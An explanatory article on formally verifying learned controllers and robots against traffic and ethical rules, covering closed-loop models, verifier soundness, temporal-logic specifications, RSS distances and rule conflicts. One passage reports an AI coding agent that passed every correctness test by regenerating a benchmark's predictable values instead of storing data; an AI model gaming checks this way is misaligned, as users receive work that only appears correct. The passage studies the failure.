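# Verifying that a deployed learned controller follows its specified decision rule

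## What has to be shown, and the terms needed

Verifying a learned controller means establishing that a machine, such as a car, drone or robot, obeys a stated rule when a neural network picks its actions. The rule may come from traffic law, an engineering standard, or an ethical judgement about whom the machine may put at risk. The controller is called "learned" because it acquired its behaviour by training on examples, unlike older automation, whose behaviour engineers wrote down.

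In conventional driving software, an inspector could check for a rule such as "stop at a stop sign" by finding and reading the lines of code that carry it out. Tesla removed such lines in version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance system, which according to Fortune (2024) replaced hand-written driving commands with a single network that takes in camera images and controls the car. Demonstrating the system on a live stream in 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that no line of code told the car to slow for speed bumps, give cyclists room or stop at a stop sign, according to the car news site InsideEVs. He said the network had learned to do these things from video of human driving. Reading the program therefore does not show whether the car obeys the rule, because the program is a long list of multiplications and additions that is much the same whatever the network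 has learned, and the car's behaviour depends on the learned numbers used in them.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence supporting an application for European approval, calls this way of driving incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" and asks permission for the car to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match the traffic around it. Its evidence is statistical, mainly collision rates lower than those of manually driven Teslas. Those rates are for a car with a human supervisor, and a low collision rate doesn't show that a car obeys a particular rule. Automated cars on public roads do break rules that can be stated in one sentence. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo's robotaxis sometimes moved off beside school buses whose red lights were still flashing.

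### A car following another car

Adaptive cruise control should hold a car at a set speed on a motorway unless that would bring it too close to the car ahead. Researchers use this problem as a standard test, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) analyses a version in which the lead car brakes abruptly. The controller is the component that picks the action, here how hard to accelerate or brake. It works from five numbers: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference between the two cars' speeds. The plant is the physical thing under control, here both cars, together with the equations that model how it moves.

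Controller and plant form a closed loop, because each action changes what the controller sees next. Let *d* be the distance between the cars in metres, *v* the follower's speed and *u* the leader's speed in metres per second, and *a* the acceleration that the controller commands. If the controller acts every tenth of a second, a simple model of the plant is:

*d*(next) = *d* + 0.1 × (*u* − *v*)

*v*(next) = *v* + 0.1 × *a*

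Suppose the distance is 50 metres, the follower's speed is 30 and the leader has already slowed to 25. One step later the distance is 49.5 metres. If the controller commanded gentle braking, *a* = −2, the follower's speed is now 29.8. The controller receives the new numbers, picks another action, and the cycle repeats. A collision can result from fifty commands that are each a little too weak, and no single one need look like a mistake, so a rule about distance is a rule about the whole loop. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) similarly distinguishes properties of a network alone, which usually constrain the network's outputs, from properties of a controlled machine, which usually constrain the states of the plant. Those states depend on the physics as well as on the network.

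Inside the controller, numbers pass through layers of simple units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, the weight, then adds up the products and adds one more fixed number, the bias. It then applies an activation function to the total. Much verification work deals with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

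*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A unit with weight −0.1 on the distance, weight 1 on the closing speed and a bias of 2 outputs 2 when the lead car is 50 metres away and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second. At 80 metres and the same closing speed, the total is −1, so the unit outputs 0. Each layer feeds the next, and the final output is the commanded acceleration. The network in *Closing the Loop* has five layers of 20 ReLU units, with roughly 1,800 weights and biases in total. That is very small by current standards, but nobody could identify which of those weights and biases encode keeping a distance from the lead car.

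Training sets these numbers. A program starts from arbitrary weights, runs the network on example situations, measures how far its actions are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The desired actions may come from human drivers or from another controller. The networks in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) learned to imitate model predictive control, a method that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Each network came in three sizes, with half, the same number and twice the neurons of a standard benchmark controller. The three sizes imitate the same controller but are different functions, so a proof about one does not carry over to the others.

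A finite set of examples cannot cover the infinitely many situations on the road. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), machine learning offers no formal guarantee that the resulting behaviour is correct. Tran and Xiang warn that slight changes to a network's inputs can produce unexpected and wrong outputs, so good performance at 50 and 52 metres is weak evidence of good performance at 51.

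### Specifications, proofs and tests

A formal specification restates the rule in mathematics or logic, so that a behaviour either satisfies it or does not. For the following car, it might require that *d* ≥ 1.4 × *v* at all times. The 1.4 is a time gap in seconds, so at 30 metres per second the car needs a distance of 42 metres. A specification for the network alone usually pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs. For example, whenever the distance is under 40 metres and shrinking at more than 5 metres per second, the commanded acceleration must be negative.

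Operating conditions are the places, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which someone claims the guarantee holds, such as dry motorways at 20 to 35 metres per second. Companies sometimes change these conditions. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo tightened its weather limits in 2026 as an interim remedy because its software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads.

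Verification means checking that the machine meets its specification. In the strict sense, it means proving this mathematically for every case within the operating conditions, such as every starting distance from 45 to 100 metres. Validation means checking that the specification, and a machine that meets it, are what people needed. The formula above fails validation because it requires a distance of zero at a standstill, so a car that rolls forward until it touches the bumper ahead satisfies it.

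Sources use "verification" and "validation" differently. *Verification and Validation of Systems in which AI is a Key Element*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, holds that their high-level definitions stay the same when a system contains AI, while CMU SEI's *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) found that the definitions still needed work. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) use "safety validation" for the whole process of ensuring that a system operates correctly and safely in its environment. The narrower senses are worth keeping because correcting a wrong formula requires a different repair from fixing a machine that doesn't follow a correct one.

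Testing means running the machine, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases and checking each result, for example in a thousand emergency stops from a thousand starting distances. Falsification is a directed search for failure, and Corso and colleagues count any violation of the specification as a failure. A search program might vary when and how hard the lead car brakes until the following car gets too close. That run is a counterexample, and one is enough to disprove the claim. A search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove the claim, however long it runs, because an untried case may still fail.

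A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property and returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown". It is usually called sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property is true, and complete if it proves every property that is true (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, *No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025).

A verifier can be sound without being complete, or the reverse. Suppose that over some set of inputs the network always brakes, at between 1 and 6 metres per second squared. A sound verifier that computes only loose bounds might place the output anywhere from braking at 8 to accelerating at 0.5, so it cannot confirm that the network always brakes. *FAME* (2026) describes this outcome as a "don't know" state, and a verifier that can end in it is incomplete. By contrast, a program might search for counterexamples and answer "proved" whenever it finds none. As Szász and colleagues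 observe, this program is complete, because it will never find a counterexample where none exists. It is also unsound, because it can miss a counterexample that does exist, so its "proved" is no stronger evidence than a long run of passed tests.

Soundness matters most for a safety claim. The scoring in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also favours soundness. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, gets none for "unknown", and loses 150 for an incorrect answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to prove it, since it can produce a counterexample for the organisers to run.

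### Six links between the rule and the machine

"This machine follows this rule" sounds like a single claim. It rests on six, and each can fail while the other five hold.

1. The formal specification says what the rule means. A legal duty to keep a safe distance may demand more room on a wet road, and a formula with a fixed 1.4 seconds leaves that out.
2. The decision logic picks the right action from true beliefs. If the car ahead is braking and the next lane is occupied, the right choice is to brake, and a machine that knows both facts might still swerve.
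3. The network computes the intended function. It has to command braking wherever braking is right, including at combinations of speed and distance that its training examples never covered.
4. Network and plant together keep the rule over time. A command to brake can be correct at every instant and still come too late for the car's weight and speed.
5. Perception delivers true beliefs. If the sensors report 60 metres when the real distance is 40, a flawless controller will follow too closely.
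6. The running software and hardware match what the analysts studied. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers reason about an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed one rounds its results and may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe a similar path, in which information flows from sensors through perception, reasoning and planning to physical action, and may be lost or altered at each boundary. They argue that even a formally verified property of a network gives practical assurance only once someone has connected it to the requirements of the whole system. For example, a proof that the network brakes when its distance input is below 40 metres does not show that the input matches the true distance, which depends on perception,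 or that braking at 40 metres is soon enough, which depends on the closed loop.

The six are easiest to separate in a machine with separate parts. The cruise controller above receives the distance as a number, so an engineer can test the sensor and the network independently. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into driving commands, and it may not have any point at which an inspector could read its distance estimate. Perception, decision and control then have to be checked together as one much larger claim, from pixels to steering. Zheng and colleagues recommend avoiding this difficulty by designing machines to expose explicit descriptions of their surroundings between perception and planning. Their recommendation does not help someone who has to assess an end-to-end machine that has already been built.

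### Relative to a specification and a model

Every proof about a machine shows that the machine meets a specification, given a model of the world. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for software written by AI agents, and its scheme fits physical machines well. In the paper's terms, the requirement gap is the difference between the recorded requirements and what people actually want, and the model gap is the difference between the model of the environment and the environment itself. There is an evaluation gap if a checker accepts a program that breaks the recorded requirements in some case the model allows. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap, provided the proof-checking software is correct, but leaves the other two open.

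In one of their cases, an AI agent had to speed up a data store. It achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test, but it did so by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. Nobody had specified that a store must keep the data its users put in it (a requirement gap), and real users' data, unlike the benchmark's, are not predictable (a model gap).

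The same thing can happen to the following car without anyone intending it. Suppose the specification is that it never hits the car ahead, and that in the plant model both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared. From 30 metres per second, each stops in about 56 metres. If the follower starts braking half a second after the leader, it loses 15 metres of its 42-metre gap, so a proof that it never collides in this situation is correct. But suppose the real follower has worn tyres and brakes at only 5 metres per second squared. It then needs 90 metres to stop, 34 more than the leader. With the 15 metres lost to the delay, it needs a gap of 49 metres, so it hits the leader. The network is unchanged and the proof contains no error, but the proof assumed that the follower could brake at 8 metres per second squared.

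Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify either outer gap as closed. Their argument is limited to open worlds, and narrower operating conditions reduce what the model has to get right, so a robot confined to a swept warehouse floor is an easier case than a car in city traffic. A runtime monitor can also check some assumptions while the machine runs, for example by detecting that the brakes are delivering 5 when the proof assumed 8.

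## Writing the rule so that it can be checked

A person can follow the rule "remain stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out", but a verifier needs a formula. Whoever writes the formula has to list the terms in the rule, tie each to something the machine can measure, and choose a logic for combining them. They also have to add the exceptions, decide which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and check that the finished set doesn't contradict itself. Nearly every step involves deciding something that the original sentence left open.

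### The terms of the school-bus rule

The sentence paraphrases section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*, which applies to drivers travelling in either direction on a road where a school bus has stopped to pick up or drop off a student. If the bus is operating "a visual signal as required by Section 547.701", the driver must stop before reaching it. The driver may proceed only when the bus moves off, the bus driver signals the driver to proceed, or the visual signal ends. Drivers don't have to stop for a bus on a separate roadway or in some loading zones on controlled-access highways. A shared left-turn lane doesn't make two roadways separate.

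The paraphrase is stricter than the statute because it lets the car go only when the signal ends. A car that followed the paraphrase exactly would stay stopped even while the bus driver waved it through.

The designer also has to decide what counts as a "visual signal". Section 547.701, in the copy published by FindLaw, requires every school bus to carry flashing red lights and permits, but does not require, a stop arm. On a narrow reading, an extended arm on a bus with broken lights is not a signal "as required". Texas DPS's *DPS Bolsters Efforts to Increase School Bus Safety* (2018) describes the signal more broadly, as either flashing red lights or a stop sign. A designer who follows the department would write the condition as "lights or arm".

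The law requires a car to stop for a bus only when the bus is picking up or dropping off a student, but a bus may also lawfully flash its lights while staff hand out food or school equipment. On camera, a child who is boarding is hard to distinguish from one who is collecting lunch. The formula should therefore leave out the purpose of the stop and require the car to stop in both cases, which makes it deliberately stricter than the law.

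After these decisions, four statements remain, each either true or false at any moment:

- *B*: a school bus stands ahead on the same roadway, near enough that the car counts as approaching it.
- *F*: the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out.
- *S*: the car is stationary, meaning that its speed is below 0.1 metres per second.
- *R*: the bus has moved off, its driver has signalled the car to proceed, or *F* has become false.

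### Putting the terms in order of time

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds words about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". It describes a single run of the machine as a sequence of moments. "Always *p*" means that *p* holds now and at every later moment, and "eventually *p*" that it holds now or at some later one, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, explain. "Next *p*" refers to the following moment. "*p* until *q*", in the weak form used here, means that *p* holds at every moment before *q* first becomes true, and for ever if *q* never does. The rule becomes:

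always ( (*B* and *F* and *S*) → (*S* until *R*) )

In words, whenever the car is stationary before a signalling school bus, it stays stationary until something releases it. *R* means that the driver *has signalled*, so it stays true after the wave ends. If *R* were true only during the wave, a car that took a second to react would be required to stay stationary again.

A car that never stops at all satisfies this formula. The condition on the left includes *S*, so a car that passes the bus at 15 metres per second never triggers it. The duty to stop therefore needs a formula of its own, in which *P* means that the car has reached the bus:

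always ( (*B* and *F*) → (not *P* until (*S* or *R*)) )

This requirement is sometimes impossible to meet. If the lights come on when the car is 10 metres away and moving at 15 metres per second, even braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 14 metres. Section 545.066 has no exception for that case. A designer who wants a formula that a car could always satisfy has to add one, for example by requiring the stop only if the car still had room to brake when the lights came on.

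Both formulas take *B* and *F* as given, but the car's perception system has to determine whether the yellow vehicle ahead is a school bus and whether its lights are flashing or only reflecting the sun. In January 2026, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car that had stopped for a bus in Austin drove on after a remote worker wrongly told it that this was not a school bus with active signals. That run satisfies the formula if *B* and *F* represent the information the car acted on, but violates it if they represent what was on the street.

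The statute also gives no distance for "approaching". If *B* becomes true at 100 metres, a car queuing 80 metres from the bus must not move forward when the queue does. If *B* becomes true at 15 metres, that car may move forward, but a car travelling at city speed would come under the rule too late to stop comfortably.

### Measuring how nearly a rule was broken

LTL describes the order in which statements become true or false. Signal temporal logic, or STL, describes measured quantities that vary over time and adds time limits to the operators. For example, "always[0, 5] *d* ≥ 1.4*v*" requires a following car to keep a gap of at least 1.4 seconds for the next five seconds. *Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) uses a timed "always" to define a state as safe if, at every moment from 0 to *T*, braking as hard as possible would keep the car from being responsible for any accident.

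STL also assigns each run a number, usually called its robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run breaks it. This signed margin follows from a few rules:

- For an inequality such as *d* ≥ 1.4*v*, the margin is the difference, *d* − 1.4*v*.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

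Suppose the rule is "always *d* ≥ 1.4*v*", and a log records distances *d* of 50, 44 and 37 metres at speeds *v* of 30, 28 and 27 metres per second. The margins, *d* − 1.4*v*, are 8, 4.8 and −0.8 metres. The margin for the whole run is the smallest of these, so the run breaks the rule by 0.8 metres. If the log had ended after two readings, the run would have passed by 4.8 metres, and it would still have passed if each true distance were 4 metres shorter than recorded.

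A search for counterexamples can use this number. Two emergency stops that pass with margins of 0.3 and 20 metres get the same result from a pass-or-fail test, but the search should try variations on the first. The number is less natural for a rule that mixes quantities. In the school-bus formula, "stationary" has a margin in metres per second, while the stop arm is either out or not. The smaller of the two has no meaning until both are on a common scale, and the choice of scale affects which part of the rule the search tries to violate.

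### Two versions of "keep a safe distance"

The Texas code also tells drivers to keep an "assured clear distance", so that, considering speed, traffic and the conditions of the highway, they can stop without hitting the vehicle ahead or veering into something else. It gives no number. One common way to supply one is a fixed distance plus a time gap:

*d* ≥ 10 + 1.4*v*

At 20 metres per second, this gives 10 + 28 = 38 metres. The fixed 10 metres also maintains a gap to the car in front at a standstill.

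Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced RSS, starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. No car can be absolutely safe, because a car surrounded by traffic can do nothing if other cars swerve into it. Drivers therefore rely on reasonable assumptions about how badly others will behave, and RSS makes such assumptions explicit.

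For following another car, the assumptions are these. The leader may brake suddenly, at up to *b*₂. The follower takes a time *ρ* to respond and may, at worst, be accelerating at *A* throughout that time. It then brakes at *b*₁ or harder. With *v* for the follower's speed and *u* for the leader's, the smallest safe distance is:

*d*(min) = *vρ* + ½*Aρ*² + (*v* + *Aρ*)² / (2*b*₁) − *u*² / (2*b*₂)

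or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the follower covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the leader's braking distance, which counts in the follower's favour. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2, own braking of 4 and lead braking of 8:

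20 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² + 22² / 8 − 20² / 16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

A car that follows at 45 metres therefore keeps a safe distance under the simple formula but breaks the rule under the RSS formula. In other situations, RSS is less strict. If the leader is pulling away at 30 metres per second, RSS requires only 25.25 metres, while the simple formula still requires 38. At a standstill, RSS requires 1.5 metres and the simple formula requires 10.

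The parameters matter as much as the shape of the formula. If the follower can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the RSS distance falls from 56.5 to 36.3 metres, which is less than the simple rule requires. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* leaves the values to discussion with regulators and calls the model an interpretation of the duty of care. It also argues against too much caution, because in most societies a car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust would block traffic. Choosing values for *ρ* and *b*₁ therefore partly decides a political question, which is how much a car may inconvenience others for the sake of safety.

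Mathematicians can prove properties of such a formula. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the RSS distance for cars travelling in the same direction, and a related one for cars driving towards each other, where both share responsibility for avoiding a crash. The proofs take the braking rates as given, and a regulator can't use them to decide whether "assured clear distance" means 56.5 metres.

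Formalising a rule can also reveal faults in it. RSS includes the principle that right of way "is given, not taken". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas restated several RSS principles in deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission, and noticed that traffic in which everyone waits for ever obeys this one, so they added a requirement that somebody be given the right of way. Their first formalisation of the ban on taking the right of way implied that a car sliding out of control through a junction on a wet road would be obliged to make everyone else give way to it. They replaced this with a rule that a car without the right of way does not go.

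They also derived a consequence that they considered a flaw in RSS itself. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for collisions between itself and others, so their formalisation of the rules permits a car to brake repeatedly in a way that leads two cars behind it to collide.

### When two rules disagree

Now suppose an ambulance comes up behind the car while it is waiting for the school bus. A second rule is "do not block priority vehicles". In Texas, section 545.156 requires a driver to pull over to the right-hand edge of the road at once and stop there until the ambulance has passed. The formula for the bus keeps the car's speed at zero, so the car cannot pull over without violating it.

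Part of the conflict comes from the formula, which turns the statute's rule that the driver must not "proceed" into a ban on moving at all. If "proceed" means "pass the bus", the car can move to the kerb and obey both rules. But on a narrow street with no room at the kerb, the ambulance can get through only if the car drives past the bus, so the rules conflict however the formula is worded. The two sections don't settle which rule takes priority, since both use "shall" and neither mentions the other.

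A verifier given both formulas without a ranking will reject every possible controller, with this street as the counterexample. More training won't help, because the fault is in the rules. An engineer could make the proof succeed by excluding ambulances from the operating conditions, but it would then no longer cover a car with an ambulance behind it.

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) met the same difficulty on a larger scale in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*. They analysed 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 coded rules for a program that advises an automated car. In the Code, "must" has legal force and "should" does not, and they point out that a "must" can override a "should". That distinction doesn't resolve the conflict between the bus and the ambulance, where both duties are legal. They also found an implicit ranking in the Code, in which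 police directions override temporary signs, temporary signs override permanent signs, and permanent signs override everyday rules. Their program doesn't represent this ranking or check for conflicts, and it leaves the final choice to the car.

Translating a rule into code can easily change it. Under the Code, drivers must use headlights in seriously reduced visibility and "may also" use fog lights. In their coded rule, fog lights *should* be on, which turns a permission into a recommendation.

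A rulebook, in the technical sense, makes the ranking of rules explicit. Each rule has a score for how badly a run breaks it, and the rules have an order of importance. To compare two actions, one looks at the most important rule on which their scores differ, and the action with the lower score wins. Suppose the car has three options, and a strip of pavement that it could partly mount:

| Action | Metres driven while the bus signals | Seconds of delay to the ambulance |
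|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 40 |
| Pull half onto the pavement | 3 | 5 |
| Drive past the bus | 25 | 2 |

A strict ranking accepts any loss on a lower rule for the smallest gain on a higher one. If the bus rule ranks higher, the car stays put and the ambulance waits. If the ambulance rule ranks higher, the car drives past the children because this saves three seconds over pulling onto the pavement. The usual fix is to add a tolerance. If delays under 10 seconds count as zero, driving past the children and pulling onto the pavement tie on the ambulance rule, so the bus rule decides between them and the car pulls onto the pavement.

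A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked. Here, for any two actions, each does better than the other on one of the two scores, so the rulebook doesn't determine which action to take unless the rules are ranked. Whoever has to supply the ranking can at least see that it is missing.

### Rules with exceptions

Many rules for robots in homes and hospitals consist largely of exceptions. SLEEC rules, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express, are designed to include these exceptions. "When" something happens, "then" the robot does one thing, "unless" some condition holds, in which case it does another. A rule can have several "unless" clauses and time limits.

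Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how a group of ethicists, lawyers, engineers, regulators and users can arrive at such rules. The group lists what the robot can sense and do, and picks the principles that apply, such as respect for a person's autonomy. It then looks for a proxy, something checkable that stands in for the principle. For autonomy the proxy might be the person's assent, which the robot can detect by voice recognition. Their example is a care robot for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Two of its rules are, in paraphrase:

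- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose that someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The alarm rule requires the robot to call within two minutes of the alarm, but the fall rule forbids a call for four minutes after the refusal. A checker finds this conflict automatically by comparing rules in pairs and exploring the timed sequences of events that each allows. The proposed repair shortens the ban to one minute, so the robot always has time to call after the ban ends and nobody has to rank the rules. The drawback is that a person's refusal prevents a call for less time.

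The fall rule has a worse fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the call in the case where it matters most. A second checker, which treats the whole set of rules as one logical problem, detects this because its users also specify what the robot must remain able to do. The repair applies the ban only if the person is responsive, so the engineers must give the robot a way to find out, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

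The second checker, LEGOS-SLEEC, looks for five faults (*LEGOS-SLEEC*, 2025): rules that can never apply without a violation, rules that conflict only in some situations, redundant rules, rules that prevent the machine from doing its job, and rule sets that still allow some unwanted behaviour. It can find the last two only if somebody has written down the purposes and dangers to check against. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), the same tool found a conflict that arises only when a patient's new consent settings restrict tracking while the system is already monitoring the patient outdoors. The new settings require the system to stop monitoring, but the monitoring goal forbids stopping, so the controller gets stuck.

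Rules can also be consistent and still impossible to follow. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) gives the example of a nursing-home robot that must not open the window when it is freezing and must open it when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. The robot can obey both rules on a warm day, so they pass a simple consistency check. But it doesn't control the weather or the user, and it cannot obey both rules if a dressed user asks on a freezing day. The stronger test, realizability, checks whether some machine could obey the rules whatever happens in its surroundings.

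Their tool extends FRET, a NASA program that turns requirements in restricted English into temporal logic. Engineers have used FRET on real designs. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report a project that used it to formalise requirements for a spacecraft that grasps debris, in a case study with 20 requirements.

When a rule has several exceptions, their order matters, and published interpretations of that order differ. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a robot that guides diabetic patients through exercises, and built software to enforce them. One rule, paraphrased, is: if the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after a minute; unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case encourage them; unless they have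 already had encouragement, in which case ask what they want; unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

The robot's response to a patient who completes every repetition and then feels pain depends on how the rule's exceptions are read. Calinescu and colleagues apply the outermost exception whose condition is true, so the robot alerts the nurse. Mirani and colleagues read the exceptions as nested, so a later one counts only if all the earlier ones apply. This patient did not do too few repetitions, so the pain exception does not count and the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues intend the nested order because it prevents needless interruptions, and they say that severe physical problems belong in the robot's basic programming, outside these rules. That choice is defensible, but a nurse who read the rule in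 English would probably not guess that it works this way.

### Can "dignity" be formalised?

"Stationary" and "flashing" are easy to express as formulas. Ethical rules use words such as "proportionate" and "dignity", and a natural objection is that no formula can capture them, because whether a response is proportionate depends on everything relevant in the situation, nobody can list all of that in advance, and sensible people disagree about cases.

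Researchers who write rules as formulas acknowledge many of the difficulties. Calinescu and colleagues accept that people may fail to agree on requirements because they interpret a value differently, and that it is hard to say when a set of exceptions is sufficient. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out two of the RSS principles, including "Be careful of areas with limited visibility", because they considered them too vague to formalise.

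One reply is to replace a general concept, such as dignity, with what it requires of one machine in one place. De Sanctis and colleagues take dignity to mean respectful treatment, and their exercise rule serves it by having the robot ask patients what they want. They ordered the rule's exceptions so that the robot acts "proportionally", first encouraging the patient, then asking, and only then suspending the session. The four experts they interviewed disagreed about why the robot should withhold a patient's data when consent is missing. One thought that this rule expressed a legal requirement, while two thought that it protected autonomy. De Sanctis and colleagues changed the rule's label, but the robot can obey the rule without anyone settling the dispute. Still, all four experts were computing academics who had published on SLEEC methods, so their approval is weak evidence of what patients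 would accept.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) expresses a rule's conditions as degrees of truth. In its example, a robot should open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but should open them even then if the user is "highly distressed". Each garment has a score, for example 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt and 1 for a dress, and the user sets a threshold, say 0.8. A user wearing a top and trousers scores 0.9 and counts as dressed, while a user wearing a sock and a hat scores 0.23 and counts as undressed. The degree of distress is calculated in a similar way from age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate.

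This handles vague boundaries well and lets the person concerned decide where they lie. It doesn't answer the deeper part of the objection, because somebody still has to decide that garments, or heart rates, are what matters. A racing heart may mean distress, or just that the user has climbed the stairs.

The objection seems right about the general concepts but much weaker against a narrow rule that the people affected have examined and accepted. Any later proof will still concern the proxy. A robot that always asks for the patient's wishes on its touchscreen satisfies its rule about dignity even if the patient can't read the screen. Verification would miss this problem, which only validation with actual patients would reveal. If the people consulted cannot agree on a proxy, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the project and consider that a good result.

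## Checking the choice between actions

A car can have a correct formula for stopping at school buses, and correct information that the bus ahead is signalling, and still fail to stop. Whether it stops depends on the part of the system that chooses between actions. Engineers have two main ways to check this part. One is to have a small hand-written module, rather than the neural network, rank the available plans and choose between them, and then to check the module exhaustively. The other is to leave the choice to the network, build a simplified mathematical model of its behaviour, and check the model.

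### Model checking

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a formula holds throughout. Suppose a decision module reads the four statements of the school-bus rule, each true or false, so that it can receive 16 different readings at any moment. The checker supplies one reading, runs the module until it acts, records the resulting state, then backs up and supplies the next. It stops when no reading leads to a new state. If some run breaks the formula, the checker returns that run as a counterexample. Otherwise the formula holds in every case, including sequences of events that nobody thought to test. The method's main limit is the number of possibilities it must explore, since a module that reads 30 yes-or-no facts can receive more than a billion different readings at each moment.

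Much of the work on ethical choices uses Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker for "belief-desire-intention" agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and rules for choosing a plan. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes two advantages of AJPF: it checks the code that the agent will run, and it does so beforehand, so the check doesn't slow the machine. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends using such agents for a machine's executive decisions so that people can verify them.

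### A robot, two people and a hole

A consequence engine simulates each action open to a robot, predicts what would happen to everyone nearby, and keeps only the least harmful actions. Alan Winfield and colleagues built one for a small robot that had to reach a target near a hole while other robots, standing in for people, moved towards the hole. The robot could save a person by getting in the way. In the simplest version, an outcome scores 0 if the person or robot is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. If every action is equally safe for the people, the robot takes one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least unsafe for the people, even if that means colliding with someone. With one person to protect, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

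In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the engine in a form that AJPF could check. A model checker needs a finite number of states, so they replaced the floor with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square in a straight line, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They proved that the robot always reached its target. They couldn't prove that nobody ever fell in, because people sometimes did, but they proved that if the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to that person, the person never falls in.

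That property held even though the second person fell in 71.9% of the time. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square nearest its target, which put the hole between the robot and the second person. Each choice was the best one available when the robot made it, but the first choice ruled out a rescue. Dennis and colleagues list this among the engine's limits. It looks only one action ahead, so it can't detect that an action will leave it with only bad options.

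They also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, and the checker tried every combination of four predicted outcomes for each: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides, the robot collides. In all 2¹⁶ (65,536) cases, if the engine selected an action that would put the human in the hole, every other action would have done so too. This result doesn't depend on the layout of the grid, but it takes the predictions as given.

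### Choosing the least bad plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, applied a similar idea to unmanned aircraft. Their agent normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for pilots. If those plans run out or fail, it asks a planner for new ones, and the planner labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. In one scenario the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. A larger number marks a graver concern:

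| Plan | Concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | A manned aircraft (4) |

The agent ranks plans as a rulebook ranks actions, by the most serious concern on which they differ, so here it turns left. In another scenario, when fuel is low, it prefers landing on an empty public road to landing in a field with power lines. Both landings endanger critical infrastructure, but in the field the aircraft might also hit objects on the ground.

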